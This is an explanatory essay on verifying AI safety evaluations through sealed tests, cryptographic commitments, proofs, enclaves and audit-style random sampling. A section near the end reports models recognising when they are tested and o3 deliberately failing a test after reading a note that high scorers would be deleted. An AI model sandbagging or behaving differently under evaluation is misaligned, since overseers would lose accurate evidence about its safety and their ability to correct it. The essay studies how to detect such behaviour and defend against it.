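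Letting somebody else read the full report is a partial remedy. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive full reports too. Under the Forum's letter, redactions would last only for a fixed period and would have to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A one-year delay would protect many trade secrets and still let outsiders eventually check the evaluator's judgement, though perhaps too late for anyone deciding now whether to use the system.

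Selection can also affect which assessments the public hears about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with several companies and calls for clearer standards on what future assessors and the public should be told. According to a footnote in the report, which a reader pointed out in a comment, companies could leave the process silently at any time. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole. Requiring evaluators to name every company that starts an assessment would prevent this.

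A redacted report could still give some facts about selection with little harm to the developer, such as the number of cases run, the number excluded for each reason and the share of the evidence withheld. A developer that wanted to hide exactly how many versions it had tried could let the evaluator publish an upper limit, which a regulator could use to set a stricter pass mark. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the developer had finished every version before testing began and had reported every result for the one it chose.

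## Do sealed tests remove the need for inspection?

A developer has already chosen its test cases when an auditor asks to see the records. A sealed test prevents the developer from choosing them. Someone outside the developer writes the cases before seeing the system, keeps them secret until the test, and publishes every result. If the system in the 100-case story failed a fifth of such cases, the report would show about 20 failures, and the developer could not leave them out.

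Sealing a test is good at stopping a developer from choosing its own cases. It does less to control which version of the system is tested, and it doesn't show that the test's author chose good cases, so sealed tests still need some inspection.

### How to run a sealed test

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed test modelled on the international school olympiads, where contestants first see the problems when the exam starts. Even the types of task would be secret. Nobody has tried the full proposal yet, but it contains most of the steps a sound procedure needs.

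| Step | Selection it blocks |
|---|---|
| An outsider writes the pool without seeing the system | The developer picks cases that its system passes |
| The outsider fixes the scoring rule, including how to treat refusals and crashed runs | Someone corrects only the unwelcome results |
| The developer fixes the version, its safeguards and its settings | The developer swaps in a safer version for the test |
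| The outsider publishes a commitment to the pool | Someone changes the cases after seeing the results |
| The outsider runs every case a set number of times | Someone stops early, or repeats the test until it goes well |
| The outsider reports every result | Someone drops failures, or the whole test |
| The outsider reveals the cases or retires them | The developer trains its next version on cases that are still in use |

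A commitment relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string, and finding a different file with the same string is impractical. The test's author publishes the hash before the test and the file afterwards, so anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the cases haven't changed. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the test's author can't later reveal a different file, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file. A bare hash of a short file might not hide it, because a developer could hash its guesses and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

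*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, has published a commitment of this kind for 1,200 hidden items. A program generates the items from a secret key, so the team can generate a new set from a new key if the items leak.

A hash doesn't show how many other pools the author prepared. An author could publish ten hashes, run ten tests and open only the pool with the best result, or try several keys and keep the set of cases that favoured a particular system. The author therefore has to enter every commitment in a public list and account for each one, much as researchers do when they register trials.

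The test also needs a rule for faults that occur while it runs. Cruz and Aji suggest allowing one retry, and only when the infrastructure fails. If the organisers found a scoring bug, they would announce it, fix it and rerun every system. Under these rules, the engineer who corrected false failures but never looked for false passes would not be able to correct results selectively.

Fixing the version of a closed model is harder, because the developer usually runs the system on its own servers while the tester sends prompts. Cruz and Aji would require the developer to name a version, but acknowledge that this wouldn't reveal hidden tools or secret routing to another model. They would report results for closed models separately, as weaker evidence than results for open-weight models, which the organisers can download and run themselves. The developer also sees the prompts, so the tester can't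 safely reuse the same pool on that developer's next system.

### When a developer can enter many versions

A developer that enters many versions and publishes one can get a misleading result even if nobody leaks any cases. If each version fails 5% of the time and results are independent, the developer would need to enter about 21 versions, on average, to get one perfect score on 59 sealed cases. The developer also learns something about the cases from each score. By keeping the changes that raised the score, it could gradually fit its system to the test without reading the cases.

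Choosing the best of several versions matters much less if the developer compares them on its own cases and enters only the winner. Any luck that put one version ahead on those cases won't carry over to the sealed ones, so the sealed score is still a fair measure of the version entered. Cruz and Aji would have each team freeze a single entry before anyone reveals the tasks.

If several versions need testing, the tester can commit to a list of them beforehand. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which adverts people will click, describes software for this. The researchers first list every version they will report, with a checksum (a kind of hash) for each, and write down how they will interpret the result, even if it goes against them. The software checks that nobody has substituted a version, then runs the test once and blocks any repeat. The researchers report every version on the list.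 *HydroJEV* (2026), on detecting cyberattacks on water networks, applies a similar rule to the data. The researchers froze the question and the analysis before generating each sealed set, analysed the set once, and afterwards used it only for development.

Both teams tested their own systems with their own tools, so readers have to trust that nobody ran a second copy in private. An AI developer could copy the software and the data just as easily. Someone other than the developer needs to hold both the sealed cases and the software that counts the versions.

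### Sealed tests in practice

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, seals only part of its AILuminate safety test. The test has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public practice set and a private official one. Publishing the practice set is fair to developers because they can see what to expect, but it also lets them train on prompts very similar to the official ones. A good official score may then show only that a system handles prompts of that style.

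Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, go further and keep all the attack prompts secret. They applied 12 known types of jailbreak to 264 harmful requests and tested eight open-weight systems. Over the 11 attacks they analysed, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. They disclose that they left out the remaining attack because their scoring system couldn't handle it properly. They will let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence.

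However, Maple and colleagues chose the harmful requests partly by screening how various systems responded to them. This needn't favour any particular system, but it means the cases weren't chosen blind. An outside reviewer would need to see the screening results to work out what difference the screening made.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned the problems from mathematicians, and OpenAI used the benchmark to promote its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the work and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. It may have kept that promise, but readers of the o3 score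 didn't know the promise existed.

Epoch AI later withheld from OpenAI the solutions to a holdout set of about 50 problems. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing the other solutions. But 50 problems can reveal only a large benefit, because the standard error of the holdout score is about 6 percentage points for a model that solves a quarter of the problems. OpenAI also received the wording of the held-out problems, so it could have tried to solve them itself.

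Keeping FrontierMath secret helped protect it from other developers, but also hid from the public how much OpenAI knew about the test. Whoever runs a sealed test should therefore publish who paid for it and who has seen the cases, while keeping the cases secret.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) sealed a test of their grading software, which scores AI agents on office tasks. The test measured whether the software could detect that somebody had corrupted the record of a task. A separate AI model wrote 28 cases, which the researchers ran once. Their three checking programs gave the expected verdict on 28, 24 and 10 of them. Kadu and colleagues say this was not blind validation, because the model that wrote the cases could read the project's code.

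The researchers then asked a fresh GPT-6 chat, which had seen only excerpts from the rules and the format of the records, to specify 56 new cases. They built the cases themselves, and 36 passed a review by another chat. The software accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. But only the design of the cases was blind, and the review had removed 20 cases before the test began.

Finally, a Gemini agent designed a set of cases and wrote the program that generated them, and the researchers ran the program without reading it. This time the software accepted 12 of 39 corrupted records as clean and rejected three of 16 sound ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, but they kept the original scores. They add that an AI agent is no substitute for an independent team. The software did much worse on the cases that its makers had the least part in writing. But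 these cases differed from the earlier ones and many of the expected verdicts are disputed, so nobody can tell how much the agent's independence contributed to the worse result.

### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography can also help when the tester can't see the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on each case, and produces a proof that each output came from the weights behind that hash. The developer can combine these proofs into one proof of the overall score, which keeps the individual outputs secret. A customer can later ask for a proof that the same weights produced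 the reply they received. South and colleagues made the test data public, but explain that a developer could also keep the data secret and publish only its hash.

For a language model, this method needs a separate proof for every token. A tiny model with 250,000 parameters took about 46 minutes per proof, though checking one took under three seconds. Newer systems can handle models that people actually use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that proves every token of a reply. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 400 test cases of that length would cost about $26. Sable doesn't hide the model, so it suits only open-weight systems.

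Another option is to run the test on secure hardware, in an enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and posts the result to a public log, along with hashes of the model, the cases and the scoring program.

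Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) tried a similar arrangement with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The auditor, the nonprofit institute AVERI, encrypted the prompts and later decrypted and scored the replies, so Google never had to see the prompts or the replies. The paper describes how the test worked but gives no safety scores.

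| Method | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs (South and colleagues) | 250,000 parameters | About 46 minutes per token |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the normal time to process the text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the normal time |
| Enclave without a graphics chip (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.2 times the cost without an enclave, and about 48 times the cost on a graphics chip |
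| Enclave with a graphics chip (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports the FlashProve cost. Enclaves are much cheaper than proofs, but they require more trust, because users have to believe that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together to break the protection. In the Gemini test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and its services also verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and accepted this limitation. Anyone who distrusts Google would get less reassurance from this pilot than from an enclave run by a company with no stake in the result.

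The proofs avoid this problem but have other gaps. FlashProve and Sable both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In one test, Sable's version predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof therefore covers a slightly different system from the one customers use, unless they also get the whole-number version. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. In a safety test, the cut could hide a dangerous answer that came after an initial refusal.

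Song proposes checking random samples of the original model's computation instead, which would take less computing. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without failing the check. The check may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a developer could turn a dangerous answer into a refusal by changing far fewer words.

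None of these methods shows that the developer chose its cases fairly. A developer could run 400 cases, produce 400 valid proofs and publish the 100 that show a pass. Committing to the whole pool and proving the total score would prevent this, but the developer could still commit to ten pools, prove the score for each and publish only the best. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Luck and colleagues show that a developer that knows the audit data in advance can get a valid certificate for a model that does much worse on fresh data. They conclude that the test data must be independent of both the model and its training.

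Sealing and proof work better together. The developer can't rehearse on an outsider's test cases if they are readable only inside an enclave, and it can't hide a bad result if the enclave automatically publishes every result to a log. The log should also record when each test starts, because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off before the test finishes.

### Who checks the test's author?

In a sealed test, the test's author chooses the cases instead of the developer, but outsiders can't check that choice either while the seal lasts. Cruz and Aji admit that with only a few sealed tasks, the ranking may depend on which abilities the organisers happened to include. An author could also write easy cases to please a developer that might hire them again.

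A test author who has never seen the system is still less able to mislead than the developer was, because the author can't pick out the cases it passes and can help it only by making the whole test easy. But if one author in ten would write a pool so easy that even an unsafe system would pass, a perfect score could multiply the odds that the system is safe by at most ten. The same limit applies when one developer in ten filters its results.

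Using several task authors, like using several evaluators, raises that ceiling if their blind spots are independent. Authors who all rely on the same published list of jailbreaks would raise it much less, because they would probably overlook the same attacks. Cruz and Aji suggest inviting tasks from the public and requiring the final set to cover several distinct abilities. They would bar task authors from entering systems in the test, and have different groups set the rules, seal the tasks, run the test and write the report. They would also publish a score for each task, so readers could see whether a few easy ones had produced a good average.

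Releasing the cases afterwards is a stronger check, because anyone can then use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the author sealed, and read them to see whether they were too easy. But the cases can't be reused once they are released, and the release may come after a hospital has connected the system to its network. An author can't safely publish a test about nerve agents. In these situations, independent reviewers could read the pool under a confidentiality agreement before the test and say publicly what it covers.

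This is still inspection, but it is easier than inspecting a developer. The reviewers need a file of prompts and a scoring rule, which contain none of the developer's trade secrets. They have to know how many sealed tests were run on the system and whether the version tested is the one customers will use, but not how many private tests the developer ran, because those tests aren't part of the evidence.

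### When the system recognises the test

Hiding the test cases from the developer doesn't stop the system from detecting that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

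Systems sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that would make a system look safer than it is. A system might also refuse dangerous requests more reliably when it recognises a test.

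Suppose a system fails 20% of cases in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and always behaves well on those. It will fail about 4% of the test cases. If the regulator's limit is 5%, the system will probably pass a large test, and adding more cases will give a more precise estimate of the 4% rate, not the 20% rate. The developer may have followed every step of the sealed procedure and be just as unaware of the problem as everyone else.

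Test writers can make it harder for a system to recognize a test by writing cases that resemble ordinary use, but they can't tell from the replies alone whether this worked. O'Brien recommends keeping systems' written reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators access to models' internal workings, and monitoring systems after release. An evaluator who can read the reasoning may catch a system that considers whether it is being tested before deciding how to answer. For a closed model, the developer must give evaluators more access than a sealed test requires.

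## Does random selection by the auditor remove the need for inspection?

Randomised testing leaves the choice of cases to chance, whereas whoever writes a sealed test still chooses its cases. The auditor starts with a numbered pool of cases, draws some by a random procedure that neither the auditor nor the developer can steer, runs every case drawn and reports every result.

Random selection by the auditor makes selection ignorable by design, because the chance of drawing any particular 100 cases is the same whether the system is safe or unsafe. A developer can also draw cases at random, but the auditor then has to trust that it did. An auditor who draws the cases knows the selection rule. If all 100 cases pass, the full likelihood ratio of 1.8 billion applies, without being reduced for the chance that the developer filtered the results. Random draws from a fixed pool are also independent,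 however similar the cases are, whereas earlier calculations had to assume independence.

The auditor's random draw controls only how cases get from the pool into the report. Someone still has to inspect the pool, and readers who weren't present need some way to check the draw.

### How many draws does a claim need?

If a system fails a share f of the pool, a random case passes with probability 1 − f, and n random cases all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n, which reaches 95% at 299 draws when f is 1%. An auditor who sees no failures in 299 draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time.

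| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Draws needed with no failures | Draws needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

A company that processes a billion tokens an hour could run 300,000 draws in an hour and a half, at 5,000 tokens per case. Scoring the replies is harder, since a person who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours. An automatic scorer is faster, but if it detects only half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many draws. False alarms matter less than missed failures, because people can check the replies that the scorer flags but would not normally look at the others.

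The auditor also needs a rule for cases that crash, because replacing them would reintroduce selection. Financial auditors face the same problem when the documents for a sampled item are missing. The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, tells them in its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, to ask whether counting the item as wrong would change their conclusion. If the auditor of an AI system counted one crashed run among 299 as a failure, the lowest failure rate they could rule out would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

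### Rerunning part of the developer's report

The auditor can also rerun cases drawn at random from the developer's report and compare the results. If 5% of the entries are wrong, and rerunning a wrong entry reveals the error, 59 draws will find at least one with about 95% probability. For a report with only 100 entries, 45 draws are enough, because the auditor doesn't draw the same entry twice.

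These spot checks can catch false entries but not omitted ones, because the auditor can't draw a case that isn't in the report. The PCAOB warns of the same problem in company accounts, where an auditor can't discover unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones. To find them, the auditor has to sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the sales records. Similarly, an auditor can check an AI developer's test log against the developer's billing records.

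*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes an approval process that makes omissions visible in another way. The company applying for approval and an independent assessor first agree on a list of tests, and the assessor checks the list for gaps. The company runs the tests, many of them in simulation, and reports only a rating for each (fail, acceptable, fair or good) so that it can keep the detailed results confidential. The assessor then runs physical tests wherever a result is missing or looks inconsistent, along with some spot checks. If too many results are missing, the vehicle fails automatically.

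In an invented example, an assessor repeats six of a vehicle company's 14 tests and gets a worse result in three, including one where a reported pass becomes a fail. Under the procedure, the assessor accepts the company's ratings for the other eight. A financial auditor would project the errors onto the unchecked items. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a twentieth of the items estimates $60,000 in total. By that reasoning, perhaps half of the vehicle company's ratings are too generous, though six tests are too few for a precise estimate.

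However, the projection is sound only if the assessor picked the six at random. De Gelder and Op den Camp let the assessor see the ratings first and leave open how to choose the spot checks. Errors among suspicious results don't show how many there are among the rest. The assessor could solve this by drawing the spot checks at random and reporting them separately from the tests they repeated out of suspicion.

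Nuclear inspectors decide how many items to check by working out how much cheating would matter. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text on the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods, describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing about 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The inspectors want to know whether anyone has diverted 75 kg, the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. Diverting that much would mean replacing at least 15 assemblies with dummies. Measuring five assemblies at random gives a 56% chance of finding a dummy, which meets the agency's 50% target for this kind of material. The agency's 90% target for plutonium and highly enriched uranium would require 14 measurements. The inspectors also count all 100 assemblies.

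The same method works when a developer reports 400 cases and no failures to a regulator that allows a failure rate of up to 5%. To hide a breach with false entries, the developer would have had to record at least 21 failures as passes. Rerunning 52 random entries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor must also confirm how many cases the developer ran, which is the equivalent of counting the assemblies.

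### How outsiders can check the draw

An auditor might steer a draw and call it random, so readers need some way to check it. Election officials deal with this in risk-limiting audits, which compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. If the sample doesn't support the result strongly enough, officials examine more ballots and may count them all by hand. Sixteen states already use the method. Texas began its first such audit in November 2026 by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*.

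The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Colorado started at 9% and now uses 3%, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*. Each county first lists its batches of ballots and the number in each batch. Officials then roll dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, which a program uses to choose ballots from the lists. For the 2024 presidential primary, they published the seed 49879697059735635258, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 Presidential Primary Election* (2024). The program is open source, so anyone with the lists can enter that seed and get the same selection.

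*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains how such a program can work. The program hashes the seed together with a counter to get a number of up to 77 digits, then divides this number by the number of ballots. The remainder identifies the ballot to check. With 10,000 test cases numbered from 0 to 9,999, the remainder would be the last four digits of the hashed number.

Officials should commit to the program and to the way they will generate the seed before they generate it in public, as *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends. They should also publish the results and the individual vote records before rolling the dice for the seed. Otherwise, a cheat who knew the seed could avoid detection by falsifying only records that nobody was going to check. The ballots must also be in a fixed order by then, because someone who knew the seed could move convenient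 ballots into the positions it would select.

*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits that protect voters' secrecy, says that officials should select the seed for the random draw only once. Without the same rule, an auditor of an AI system could secretly try one seed after another until the draw contained only cases that the system passes.

The developer would first fix the version of the AI system to be tested and, if the auditor planned spot checks, hand over its full report. The auditor would then publish a hash of the numbered pool of cases and roll dice to generate the random seed. The prompts could stay secret because the public needs to see only which numbers came up. But the seed shows only which cases the auditor should have run. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) makes this point about elections, where only people watching the audit can confirm that officials examined the right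 ballots. In Colorado, the most common reason for a mismatch is that the audit board fetched the wrong ballot. An auditor who reran a case with the wrong system prompt would be making a similar mistake.

A small random sample can be strong evidence. The winner of the Senate race led by 12 percentage points. In a simple two-candidate race, at least 6% of the ballots would have to be wrongly recorded to give the wrong candidate that lead, because each switched vote changes the margin by two votes. If 49 random ballots all matched their electronic records, officials could rule that out with 95% confidence, using the same formula as before. For a one-point lead, they would need about 600 matching ballots. Some people reject sampling altogether, including the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who wrote after the Texas announcement that "a dice roll is not an audit" and called for a full hand count and publication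 of every chain-of-custody record.

The demand for custody records is more justified, because no sample can make up for missing or altered ballots. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists the assumptions behind these audits, including that nobody alters the ballots after voters cast them and that officials know the total number. If they don't know the total, some ballots may have no chance of selection. A developer usually has no equivalent of a ballot box that holds all its private test runs.

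### Choosing the pool

A random draw from a filtered pool keeps the filter's bias. Suppose a system would fail 500 of 10,000 cases, or 5%. If the developer removes 450 of those failures before giving the auditor the pool, the system will fail only about 0.5% of what remains. Even if the auditor then draws cases at random in public, the result will be an accurate estimate of the 0.5% rate, not the original 5%.

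Different pools answer different questions.

| Pool | What a random draw estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the developer's report | How many entries are false | Cases the developer left out |
| Every case the developer ran | The failure rate in the developer's own tests | Cases it never thought of |
| Cases written by outsiders | The failure rate on those cases | Problems the writers overlooked |
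| Customers' recent requests | The failure rate in recent use | Rare attacks and new uses |

A customer usually cares most about the failure rate in actual use. Even if the auditor samples randomly from real conversations, the developer might have to remove private ones before the auditor could see the pool. People may ask about different things in private, so the sample may not reflect that rate.

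The mix of requests can also change after the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which concerns experiments on people, recommends that researchers state which users, tasks and settings their findings cover. A test report could state the same for the pool of requests the auditor sampled from. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose requiring companies to upload detailed driving data after approval, so that assessors can add tests as traffic changes. An AI developer could similarly let the auditor draw a new sample from recent requests every few months.

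### Rare failures need a deliberate search

Random testing finds failures about as often as they occur in the pool. If one prompt in ten million produces a working recipe for a nerve agent, 300,000 random draws have only about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and one who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it. Testing autonomous vehicles by random driving has a similar weakness. Showing that a vehicle was safe would take an infeasible number of hours, many of them spent in easy situations.

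An auditor also needs adversarial search, in which skilled testers deliberately look for failures and follow up whatever seems to work. The auditor shouldn't combine the results with those from the random sample. If three of 300 random cases fail, and testers cause 20 failures in 50 deliberate attempts, the combined failure rate is 6.6%. That figure measures neither the failure rate in ordinary use nor the chance that an attack will succeed.

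Accountants distinguish sampling from searching for unusual items. The audit-sampling guide from AICPA (2017), the professional body for American accountants, doesn't count scanning the records for unusual items as sampling, because the auditor doesn't project the findings onto the whole population. The PCAOB also tells auditors to examine every item that is too important to leave to chance. An auditor of an AI system could likewise examine all of the most dangerous cases in the pool.

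### Combining random cases with adversarial search

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that answers staff questions and carries out some tasks on its network. Outsiders write a pool of cases, and the auditor divides it into three groups, or strata: single requests, long conversations and network tasks. The auditor then draws 299 cases at random from each group. If network tasks made up 1% of the pool, drawing all 897 cases from the whole pool would include only about nine of them.

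| Group | Failures in 299 draws | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Share of use now | Share of use next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Long conversations | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 9% | 25% |
| Network tasks | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 1% | 15% |

Weighting the estimates by how the hospital uses the system gives an overall failure rate of about 0.13% now and 0.85% next year, a more than sixfold rise although the system hasn't changed. Using the upper limits gives 1.2% and 2.2%. The hospital can make this calculation only if the auditor publishes a result for each group, and it has to assume that the cases in each group resemble its own.

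Each upper limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 14%. To show with 95% overall confidence that all three rates were below 1%, an auditor would need 408 draws from each group with no failures.

Before the draw, the auditor sets aside the 40 most dangerous cases and runs them all. Three specialists then spend five days attacking the system and find two ways to make it delete the hospital's backups. The auditor also reruns 52 cases chosen at random from the 400 that the developer reported as passes.

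| Part of the test | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 0, 3 and 12 failures | The failure rate in each group of the pool is probably below its upper limit |
| The 40 most dangerous cases | No failures | The system passed these 40 cases when the auditor ran them |
| Adversarial search | Two working attacks | An attacker can make this system delete the backups |
| Spot check of the developer's report | All 52 entries match | False entries are unlikely to be hiding a failure rate above 5% in the reported cases |

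The two attacks don't contradict the low failure rate on single requests, because staff may never type anything like them. They also don't show how often attacks would succeed. If the specialists had found nothing, the auditor could have said only that three people with their skills and access had failed to find an attack in five days. The report should therefore describe the specialists' access, the methods they tried and the time they spent on each.

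If the developer then blocks both attacks, it has created a new version, and the random results came from testing the old one. The auditor needs a new random sample of cases the developer hasn't seen, partly to check that the change hasn't made the system worse at ordinary work. The specialists also need time to look for ways around the fix.
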